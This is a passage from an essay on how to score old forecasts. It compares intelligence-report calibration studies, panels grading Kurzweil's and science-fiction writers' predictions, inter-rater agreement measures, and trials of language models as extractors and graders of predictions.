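Lehner and colleagues tried their method on nine forecasts by the private intelligence company Stratfor, three documents from the defence publisher Jane's and two US National Intelligence Estimates. The documents covered terrorism and countries such as Iran, Iraq and Sudan. The researchers extracted 237 events, leaving out any that were conditional on something else.

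Three experienced professionals read all 14 documents and could decline to assign a probability to an event. All three assigned one to 201 events. Their intraclass correlation was 0.70, meaning that about 70% of the variation in their probabilities came from differences between the events and the rest came from the readers. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%, so some people consistently read more confidence into forecasts than others do.

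One document described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers put the chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 50% and 30%. They had good reason to differ, because "determined" describes what Turkey wanted, and the author never said how likely Turkey was to succeed.

When both raters gave a verdict on an outcome, they agreed 79% of the time. The researchers also accepted a single verdict if the other rater didn't know. This left 115 events that had happened, 72 that had not, and 50 without a usable verdict.

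| Average inferred probability, rounded | Events | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | 39 | 33% |
| 50% | 13 | 23% |
| 60% | 15 | 47% |
| 70% | 29 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 85% |
| 90% | 51 | 80% |
| 100% | 6 | 83% |

The inferred probability at each level differed from the share of events that happened by an average of 11 percentage points. Forecasts at 60% and above averaged about 80%, but 73% of those events happened, so the forecasts, as these readers understood them, were slightly overconfident. Mistaken verdicts about what happened could explain part of that gap. When the researchers corrected for disagreement between outcome raters, the share of events that happened at the 90% level rose from 80% to 84%.

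The documents did worse on average error. The mean gap between the inferred probability and the outcome was 0.36, not much better than the 0.50 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. The researchers attribute this to the choice of forecasts, because people writing short reports skip foregone conclusions and write about uncertain events that they think will probably happen. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster publishes only her 75% forecasts, her average error will be 0.375. Essayists also leave out the obvious, so a poor average error may reflect their choice of topics, and calibration is a fairer test of their published forecasts.

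Readers inferred most of these probabilities years after the events, so hindsight could have affected their numbers. The researchers compared 135 such forecasts with 52 that readers had interpreted in advance and found that the two groups were similarly calibrated. The comparison is only mildly reassuring because the groups came from different documents.

Readers may also mix their own opinions into the probabilities they infer from a text. In a later study by Stastny and Lehner, the probabilities that readers attributed to intelligence reports correlated strongly with the readers' own expectations. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* argues that this casts doubt on whether the numbers measured what the reports implied. However, the correlation could also arise if the reports persuaded their readers.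 A scorer can at least check for the problem by also asking readers for their own probabilities, as Lehner and colleagues did with their last three documents.

### The Canadian forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Internal drafts had numbers next to the words, such as 1 out of 10 for "very unlikely" and 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". The analysts and their managers had chosen these numbers, so Mandel and Barnes could test the forecasts as the unit meant them, without relying on outside readers to interpret the words.

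The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The unit had given numbers to 1,943 of these. The rest used words like "could" and "might", and the unit considered them too vague to quantify. Two outside experts coded the outcomes, and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded. They could clearly determine the outcomes of 1,562 forecasts. The researchers excluded 48 that were made by teams or had missing data, and scored the remaining 1,514.

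The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score for giving every event the same probability, the overall share of events that happened. Discrimination measures how much the share of events that happened varied across the unit's probability levels. Calibration error is the weighted average of (p − o)² from the first section. The analysts' discrimination was 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study of political experts.

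The analysts were underconfident, particularly about questions that were difficult or important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes looked for a formula that would make the forecasts more extreme by the right amount. If f is the original probability, the corrected one is

f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

which turns 75% into about 92%, and 90% into about 99%. Rounding the results to the unit's own scale reduced the typical calibration gap from 12.7 points to 4.6. The researchers chose the correction using the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

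Lehner and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.018, almost the same size as the Canadian analysts' but toward overconfidence. Differences in how readers translate words into probabilities can produce this kind of reversal. If outside readers had taken the Canadians' "almost certain" to mean 99% instead of 90%, the same analysts would have looked well calibrated at that level.

The result also depends on which forecasts a scorer leaves out. When Mandel and Barnes added the "could" and "might" forecasts and treated each as 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still good. In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they could score 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

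### Five readings of "probably around 2010"

Suppose an essay from 2001 says AI will surpass people "probably around 2010". Five readers each write down the probability they think the phrase implies for this happening by the end of 2010.

The AI that the essay predicted did not arrive, and five readers assign the prediction different probabilities. Reader A thinks "probably" means 70%, but spreads that probability over several years centred on 2010, so only half of it, 35%, falls before the deadline. Reader B treats 2010 as the midpoint of the author's expectations and writes 50%. Reader C writes 60%. Reader D also thinks "probably" means 70%, but takes 2010 as the deadline and so keeps the full 70%. Reader E finds the essay very confident and writes 85%.

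| Reader | Chance by 2010 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| B | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| C | 60% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| D | 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| E | 85% | 0.72 | −1.90 |
| Average probability | 60% | 0.36 | −0.92 |

E's reading gives a Brier score about six times the score from A's, though the words and the outcome are the same. Another forecaster who gave a 45% chance in 2001 would have a Brier score of 0.20. The essayist scores better than that forecaster on A's reading and worse on the other four.

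A and D agree about "probably" but end up 35 points apart because they interpret "around" differently. The scorer could ask each reader for the chance of arrival by 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020 to find out how wide a period each had in mind, which a table of probability words wouldn't show.

Averaging the probabilities before scoring also favours vague authors. The five individual Brier scores average 0.389, while the averaged probability gets 0.36. The difference, 0.029, is the variance of the readers' numbers, and the same relationship holds for any set of readers:

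average of the readers' Brier scores = Brier score of the average + variance of their numbers

Averaging readers' probabilities before scoring helps a forecaster more when readers disagree more about what a phrase means, so a scorer should also publish the score from each reader's probability. Random differences between readers will partly cancel over a long record, but a reader who consistently interprets phrases as more confident than the others do will affect the score of every forecast.

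### Language models as readers of probability words

A language model could interpret thousands of old passages at little cost, but *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) found that early models handled probability words poorly unless they had extra training. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 123 people and found significant differences on 12 of 17 expressions. The median probabilities for "likely" were 15 points apart, though those for "almost certain" were the same.

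In the study by Belem and colleagues, seven of ten models matched people's most common answers better than individual people did. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models on 11 words. Together, the models ranked the words in the same order as people, but their numbers were generally somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. People were split on this word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%.

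Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. The much smaller Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, worse than the 25 it would have got by always answering 50.

The information a model has about the outcome is a bigger problem for scoring old predictions. Belem and colleagues showed models sentences in which a speaker expressed uncertainty about a statement that was either true or false. Six of the better models assigned the same expressions probabilities that were an average of 7 points higher when the statement was true, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the difference was almost 50 points.

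A model that shifts its reading of a forecast toward the known outcome would make forecasters look better than they were. Suppose an author meant 70%. If a model reads the forecast as 73.5% when the event happened and 66.5% when it didn't, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.07 for a hit and from 0.49 to 0.44 for a miss. Newer models may be less susceptible, but we can't tell from Petridis and colleagues' results because they tested words on their own. A scorer could replace the predicted event with a neutral placeholder before showing the passage to a model, as long as enough context remains to interpret it.

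### From intelligence reports to essays about AI

A scorer can apply the same procedure to essays, but the good agreement and calibration in these studies may not carry over. The Canadian analysts had a common scale, managers who reviewed their wording, and a duty to be as specific as possible. They also set aside conditional forecasts, which were 15% of their judgements and may make up a larger share of the judgements in an essay about AI.

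Essayists often express confidence through emphasis or irony, and readers who judge by tone alone can disagree about how sure someone was, as they did over Yudkowsky's remarks on many-worlds. Suppose an essayist in 2001 wrote, "Sure, and by 2010 robots will be doing our taxes." A reader who saw only that sentence might record it as a confident forecast when the author was mocking the idea, so readers need the whole essay.

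Kent complained about expressions such as "I'd drop dead of surprise if", which sound definite but give no usable odds. He also considered stacked hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives "we believe it likely" a probability of only 56%. Kent thought writers almost never intend this, and that "likely" alone should set the odds. Scorers could likewise ignore "I think" in "I think it will probably", which is common in essays.

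Without standard terms, both people and language models may be bad at judging how certain a speaker is. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (2024) tested how well language models could infer other people's uncertainty from conversations. Even where they had some success, the models explained at most 7% of the variation in that uncertainty. People also had trouble with social dialogue.

A single essayist will usually have made too few predictions for a calibration table like the one for the 14 documents, which had only four events at the 30% level out of 187 judged. The scorer may do better to search the essayist's other writing for passages where she put a number next to a word she often uses, and show them to the readers before they start.

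## Panels of raters: Kurzweil, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Lehner and colleagues had some people interpret each forecast and others judge whether the event had happened. In most attempts to grade old predictions about technology, the same raters do both jobs. They read a statement and grade it using a rubric, a set of written rules for assigning grades. The result is usually the percentage of predictions that came true, which doesn't account for how confident the author was. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, these percentages range from 3% to 94%.

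### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later. He expected most technology to improve exponentially or faster, and he thought this made the future easier to predict. When he graded his own predictions for 2009, he counted 102 out of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 out of 147, or 86%, in another. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, wrote that the 127 include 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%.

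Kurzweil knows best what he meant, but he had a business reason to grade himself generously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, enterprises such as Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted a more independent verdict, and published one in 2013 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. A companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that 18 people volunteered and nine of them did some grading. Each received the statements in a different random order and used a scale from 1 to 5, for "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" and "false". The volunteers had lived through 2009 and knew that the predictions were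 Kurzweil's.

Of the grades they gave, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a separate group of volunteers on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good works, the figures were 30% and 57%. Both groups graded the same book, so the gap shows how much the result can depend on who does the grading.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% was much better than chance, but when a commenter asked for the chance rate, the only answer was that his view was a "subjective impression". The predictions were too varied for anyone to work out how many a random guesser would get right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the book as one of five case studies.

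Commenters also noticed that the score depends on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements, and one of the volunteers graded the first false and the second true. A scorer who treated them as one prediction would have recorded a single miss. Splitting can also lower a score. Suppose an author makes six correct predictions, one wrong one, and three more that fail because they depend on the wrong one. The author scores six out of seven (86%) if the scorer counts the four failed predictions as one, but six out of ten (60%) if the scorer counts them separately.

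### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 people sent in grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, told them to follow their intuition when the wording was ambiguous and to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. They also had to judge the predictions against the world of 2019 and disregard the pandemic, which had just made remote teaching and meetings normal, both of which Kurzweil had predicted. The volunteers again knew whose predictions they were grading.

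Kurzweil did much worse this time. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12% of his predictions as true, 12% as weakly true, 10% as undecided, 15% as weakly false and 52% as false.

The raters judged "the existence of the human underclass continues as an issue" to be the most accurate statement. Armstrong argued that it was less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. The raters gave the most "cannot decide" grades to the statement that people now fully recognized that the brain has many specialized regions. A commenter objected that this was hardly a prediction, because anatomists had known it for centuries.

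Some readers suggested that Kurzweil was basically right but ten years too early. Armstrong thought most of the predictions would stay true once they came true, so the score should rise over time. If scorers ignore dates, almost any technological optimist will therefore seem more accurate when scored later.

### How far the raters agreed

The share of statements on which two raters agree can be misleading, because people who grade at random will sometimes choose the same grade. Suppose two raters grade 100 predictions as wrong, unclear or right, and agree on 70 of them. Each uses "wrong" 50 times, "unclear" 20 times and "right" 30 times. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, the chance of agreeing on any one prediction would have been

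0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had instead used "wrong" 80 times and the other two grades 10 times each, chance agreement would have been 0.66, and the same 70 matches would give a kappa of only 0.12. This matters for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions because raters who call most statements false will often agree even if they can't tell which ones are true.

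If one rater answers "weakly false" and another answers "false", ordinary kappa counts this as a complete disagreement, just as it would for "true" and "false". On a five-point scale, a scorer should use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close grades.

Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the grades for each statement and didn't report kappa. The standard deviation is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when half the raters say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97, which he called a medium tendency to agree. His follow-up, *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, lists the mean and spread for every statement.

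As a rough estimate, at least 44% of the variation in the 2019 grades came from raters disagreeing about the same statement. The variance of all the grades together, calculated from the percentages above, is about 2.1, and the average variance within a statement must be at least 0.97², or 0.94. In Lehner's study, such disagreement accounted for about 30% of the variation among the readers who assigned probabilities to intelligence forecasts.

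The raters all agreed on only five statements, which they graded "false". All five were about virtual reality or lifelike telepresence, so they were hardly independent tests of Kurzweil's judgement. The raters disagreed most about the statement that computing was everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". They may have had different students in mind, or different ideas of "rarely". Raters can also misread the instructions. One commenter warned that somebody would probably take 5 to mean "true", and Armstrong planned to look for people who gave the opposite grade on statements where nearly everyone else agreed.

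### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. People often reply that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to test that claim on the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

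Arb left out the writers' fiction and gathered as many of their non-fiction books, essays and interviews as it could get in digital form. The resulting 475 files covered about a third of their non-fiction. Arb then searched the text for patterns that suggest a prediction, and people looked through it by hand. This sample is much less selective than a list of famous correct predictions, but it isn't random, because it depends on which works were available and how each prediction was worded.

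Paid online workers helped grade the hundreds of predictions that Arb found. A prediction got 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb also checked answers itself and offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected because of their feedback. A later study used much the same rubric with language models as graders.

Each prediction also got a difficulty rating:

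1. People generally knew it already.
2. It was the consensus among experts.
3. It was speculative but followed an existing trend.
4. It went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go on.

The raters gave these ratings decades later, so hindsight may have made the correct predictions look easier than they were. Karnofsky doesn't mention any attempt to hide the writers' names from the raters.

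Karnofsky compared the three writers on predictions that mostly looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Author | Share correct | Karnofsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | About half | Very impressive, because many hits were detailed and not obvious |
| Clarke | About the same as Asimov | In between, with less impressive hits and many claims that were hard to score |
| Heinlein | About 35% | Bad, with many hits that were obvious or hard to interpret |

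One of Asimov's hits was his 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to see callers, study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein got credit for predicting that time travel would not exist. He also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, which impressed Karnofsky until he found another passage in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer colds. An author who predicts both outcomes is sure of one hit and one miss, so those results don't measure his foresight.

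The difficulty ratings were also unstable. Karnofsky gave examples from the strictest category, which required a difficulty of at least 4. After he drafted his text, Arb lowered the difficulty rating of one of Clarke's hits to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed. Asimov had only one miss in that category, so a few such changes could noticeably alter his record on hard predictions.

Karnofsky concluded that the overall record was "fine" and called the writers collectively mediocre but not clueless. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), similarly concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

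Karnofsky argued from this that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously, because the researchers who make them put in far more effort than three novelists guessing off the cuff. The study is evidence against the claim that long-range prediction is hopeless, but it's weaker evidence that any given forecast about AI is reliable. Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark for "fine" and had to judge by how hard the predictions looked. The study also didn't test whether more effort makes long-range forecasts better.

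### Luu's harsher grades

In September 2022 the engineer and blogger Dan Luu published a much less favourable assessment of futurists. To avoid picking the futurists himself, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and left out those with no predictions he could grade. He graded each prediction as written, so every part of it had to be true by the stated date.

By this standard, Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu considered John Naisbitt (*Megatrends*) and Alvin Toffler (*Future Shock*) too vague to score. For Kaku, he graded a 1997 book from the start to somewhere in the middle, skipping everything that Kaku said "may" happen.

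The estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy now look like this:

| Who graded | Predictions graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Those for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

The figures for the three groups of volunteers are shares of all the grades they gave, and they include "weakly true".

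Luu presented his 7% as a check on the famous 86%, but he didn't grade the same predictions. He used a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had linked to, which paraphrases Kurzweil's books. Luu was the only grader, so there's no way to measure agreement between graders. He knew who had made each prediction and what had happened, though he avoided reading other people's evaluations until he had finished his own. He didn't look up three items, including one on prototype flying vehicles, because he thought the score was too low for them to matter. By his account, including the arguable omissions would give Kurzweil 7 out of 62, or 11%.

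Luu also graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on the strict standard, and Luu thought he would score 7 or 8 if he got credit for being roughly right, as futurists often do. Leniency alone would raise his score from 50% to between 78% and 89%. Yegge thought people had been too generous to him.

Yegge did far better than Kurzweil under the same rules, which suggests that strictness explains only part of Kurzweil's low score. But Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, and Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead in a field he worked in.

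### Luu's objections to the panels

Luu argued that Armstrong's percentages didn't measure how many predictions were true. The 12% for 2019 is the share of all grades, across all raters and statements, that were "true". Because raters could skip statements, some statements counted more than others. Luu preferred to average the grades for each statement, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", while 32 were close enough to 5 to count as "false".

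A LessWrong member who disagreed with Luu recalculated the results after removing nine raters with many gaps. The same panel can give Kurzweil very different scores:

| Rule | Result for 2019 |
|---|---|
| Share of grades that were "true" or "weakly true" | 24% |
| Share of grades that were "true" | 12% |
| Statements whose most common grade was "true" | 14 of 105 (13%) |
| Statements whose median grade was "true" | 6 of 105 (6%) |
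| Statements whose average grade rounds to "true" | 3 of 105 (3%) |

The skipped statements make little difference for the 2019 predictions. The raters filled in about 86% of the possible grades, and Armstrong got almost the same percentages when he left out the four people who had skipped around. Luu's objection is stronger for the 2009 predictions, where he counted only 506 grades, or about three per statement. One person graded every statement and another graded 68% of them, so these two supplied more than half of the grades. Nobody else graded even half of the statements.

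A small minority of raters can shift Luu's averages a lot. If 29 of 34 raters call a statement true and five call it false, the average is 1.59, which rounds to "weakly true". For one of Kurzweil's statements, about cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, the most common grade was "true", but the average was about 2.5 because many raters chose "false" or "weakly false". The raters may have disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. The median is a better summary here because a few unusual readings can't move it much, and a scorer should publish the spread with it.

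Luu made a similar complaint about Karnofsky's use of the Arb study. Karnofsky left out the predictions with a grade of 1, which were ambiguous or near misses. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous ones and count near misses as wrong. Suppose an author made 100 predictions, of which 40 were right, 40 wrong, 10 ambiguous and 10 near misses. Karnofsky's method gives 40 out of 80, or 50%, and Luu's gives 40 out of 90, or 44%. Luu acknowledged that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still do much better than the futurists he had graded.

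He also distrusted the raters, arguing that LessWrong readers often upvote comments that are plainly wrong. The LessWrong member replied that upvoters and raters are different people, and that Armstrong had named nearly half of the 2019 raters, so anyone can look up what many of them have written. A panel of like-minded readers could still share the same mistakes, and these would count as agreement in the kappa score.

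### Why the verdicts differ

Armstrong's panel rated Kurzweil's prediction about privacy in 2019 the second most accurate of the 105 statements. Kurzweil had written that people would try to protect their privacy with "near-unbreakable" encryption, but that privacy would remain a major issue, with practically every move a person made stored in some database. Luu graded the prediction false. The paraphrase he used refers to "unbreakable" codes and says that public places and workplaces are monitored everywhere and "all actions are recorded permanently". A database of phone locations and purchases would support Kurzweil's sentence but wouldn't make the paraphrase true, so Luu and the panel may have given different grades even though they agreed about the state of privacy in 2019.

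Kurzweil also lost his best grade because of the choice of text. Luu's list left out the statement that the underclass would continue to exist and instead included "the basic needs of the underclass are met", which Luu graded false.

**Neural networks and genetic algorithms.** Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use in 2019. Genetic algorithms are programs that improve solutions by imitating evolution. Luu graded the prediction false and pointed to the word "and". Neural networks were in wide use by 2019, so a scorer who split the prediction in two would record one hit and one miss. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment thought Kurzweil deserved credit even if he was wrong about genetic algorithms, because people in 1999 would have dismissed the prediction.

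Requiring every part of a prediction to be true can greatly lower the score of someone who writes long sentences. If each part of a three-part prediction has an independent 70% chance of being right, the whole prediction will be right only 34% of the time. One reader who demanded that every part be basically right gave Kurzweil 10–20% where Armstrong had given him more than 50%, and said the score would rise if he graded each sentence separately. The scorer should split separate claims, but all-or-nothing grading makes sense when the parts form a single claim, such as that a device will be both cheap and reliable.

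**Computers and creativity.** One passage in Arb's study said that society "may well" use computers' ability to foster human creativity "to its fullest". Arb graded this as unambiguously right. Luu would not have graded it at all, because "may well" is compatible with any outcome. Luu is right that it can't count as unambiguously right, and "to its fullest" is also too vague to check.

But a scorer who drops every hedged prediction keeps only the ones the author stated flatly. One LessWrong commenter was at first annoyed that Luu criticized futurists for being too certain while refusing to grade anything uncertain, but later agreed that a prediction with "may" is less useful for a track record than a flat assertion or a probability. When the predicted event is clear, readers can turn "may well" into a probability, as Lehner and colleagues did with other phrases, and the scorer can then give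 the prediction a Brier score.

### Muehlhauser's obstacles

Three years before the Arb study, Luke Muehlhauser tried to learn from old long-range forecasts and gave seven reasons why this was difficult, including loose wording, missing facts, unstated confidence and the lack of a baseline. His examples show how these problems affect a panel of raters.

A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to grade. A 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is less precise. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but its graders found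 two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

An accuracy rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Karnofsky mentions two other studies of old forecasts that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, which he couldn't interpret without knowing how hard the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, but Luu points out that Caplan generally takes the safe side against people who have said something rash. His record is good evidence that he knows which claims to bet against, but it doesn't show that he could foresee a major change. Muehlhauser suggests comparing old forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same time, or with a simple continuation of the existing trend.

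Muehlhauser's other three obstacles make it hard to draw lessons even from well-graded forecasts:

- **Weak incentives.** Most forecasters had no reason to think that anyone would check, so their records may not show how accurate they could have been.
- **Unclear causes.** Without a controlled experiment, it's hard to know why some forecasters did better. Luu attributes success to deep knowledge of a subject, but he compared futurists from a list with people he already remembered as accurate.
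- **Doubtful relevance.** Old forecasts may differ too much from the ones that matter now. Karnofsky used casual remarks by novelists to defend detailed research on AI, and the two have little in common besides looking decades ahead.

Grading forecasts also takes a lot of work. Arb spent five person-weeks just gathering its material. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge could in principle settle almost any vague forecast, but that this is often too expensive. He collected other long-range forecasts that he might have graded himself, but decided the results would not be worth the effort. In an article for Open Philanthropy, he used Richard Albright's 2002 grades for 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, because they were good enough that repeating the work would have added little.

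## Language models as raters

Arb's study of the three science-fiction writers took about eight person-weeks, more than half of it spent gathering the texts. Language models could do much of the remaining work of finding and grading the predictions. In the few trials so far, models have done better at finding predictions than at grading them.

### One article by Asimov

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools, tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, on an article that Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star. He told them to extract only predictions related to technology and to grade them 2, 1 or 0, as Arb had done.

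Arb had listed 14 predictions from the article, and the model listed 15. Spicer used another model call to match the two lists, which paired the model's predictions with 10 of Arb's. Some of Arb's predictions matched several of the model's because the model had worded its own more narrowly. Arb and the model gave the same grade to seven of the 10. The model missed four of Arb's predictions, two about birth rates and two about space. Spicer suspected that the model had left out the first two as unrelated to technology and had folded the other two into broader predictions about space.

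These numbers come from a single run that Spicer considered representative. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, while o1 found 12 to 17. Two scorers using GPT-4o could therefore start with lists of very different lengths. Running the extraction several times would at least show which predictions turn up every time.

The models' grades were generally harsher than Arb's, so Spicer changed the prompt a few times to bring them closer. He thought more examples could raise the agreement to about 90%. But he was adjusting the prompt to fit Arb's grades for the same article, so the agreement doesn't show that a model would reach those grades by itself. To test that, he would have needed to try the final prompt on another article without changing it further. Arb had also published its grades in 2022, so they may have been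 in the models' training data.

Seven matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If we include the predictions the model missed, it reproduced both the prediction and the grade for only 7 of Arb's 14. Asimov's predictions were also fairly explicit, and Spicer didn't know whether the method would work on texts that only imply their predictions, as many essays about AI do.

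### Trials on writing about AI

Spicer's follow-up, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), used a 2021 scenario of the coming years by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Spicer listed 33 predictions by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini listed 29, and he considered 23 of them valid, including two that he had overlooked. One of those two was in a passage containing the words "I predict".

The model's grades were poor, differing from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 2. Spicer had graded 12 of the 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023 as right, 5 as ambiguous and 2 as wrong, so marking all 19 as right would have given an average difference of only 0.47. The model couldn't search the web, and its training data ended in October 2023, which probably explains some of its errors. Spicer still found most of its explanations compelling, so a convincing explanation isn't a reliable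 sign that a grade is right. His own grades were rough too. He spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to a colleague.

The largest project of this kind covers Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), Dave Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and grade them as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus's checkable claims were right more often than wrong, and that his specific technical criticisms were his best work.

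No person verified the grades, so the dataset has no known error rate. In a Hacker News discussion copied on Frontpage, Goldblatt said the main grades came from Claude's own judgement, without a published table of sources. As a cross-check, ChatGPT compared 164 themes with AI companies' documentation. The two models agreed on clear groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, but disagreed on borderline ones. One commenter objected that a company's blog is unlikely to confirm criticism of the company.

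Another commenter pointed out that the dataset grades each claim separately, even when Marcus uses a true claim to support a false one. A critic who correctly says a hundred times that chatbots make mistakes, then wrongly concludes that the industry will collapse this year, would score 99%. Goldblatt invited readers to check the grades themselves. They could estimate the models' error rate to within about seven percentage points by grading 200 randomly chosen claims by hand.

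Luu's 2026 article *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* is about a writer who argues that AI progress has stalled and the business will fail. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, then checked it by reading or skimming the posts it linked to. He thought ChatGPT had misread some of the posts, generally in ways that would have made Zitron look wrong.

Luu also asked ChatGPT and Claude to check his finished article. Both found minor errors. ChatGPT found everything that Claude did and more, but it also objected to jokes. Luu thought such checks had improved from nearly useless to "halfway decent" within a year. After publication, a reader noticed that a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

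Models can also grade a forecaster's reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes four studies in which models scored explanations that people wrote in forecasting tournaments. The scores tracked accuracy better than older methods of text analysis did, but they were more reliable at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. Features that made an explanation look good to human raters weren't always associated with accuracy. A scorer could use such a model to flag weak arguments in an old essay, but these results don't justify judging predictions by their reasoning instead of their outcomes.

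### Predictions that change during extraction

Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, take a year to train and use up much of Nvidia's chip output. o3-mini merged the first three claims into one prediction and dropped the fourth. Under all-or-nothing grading, Kokotajlo would then get no credit for any of the three if one was wrong.

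Models can also make a vague claim more precise than its author did. In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2024, China's leaders privately come to expect that they could safely annex Taiwan sooner. o3-mini turned this into a prediction that "by 2030" the government would use AI propaganda to speed up its timeline, though the passage doesn't mention 2030. The model later graded this prediction even though it was only 2025.

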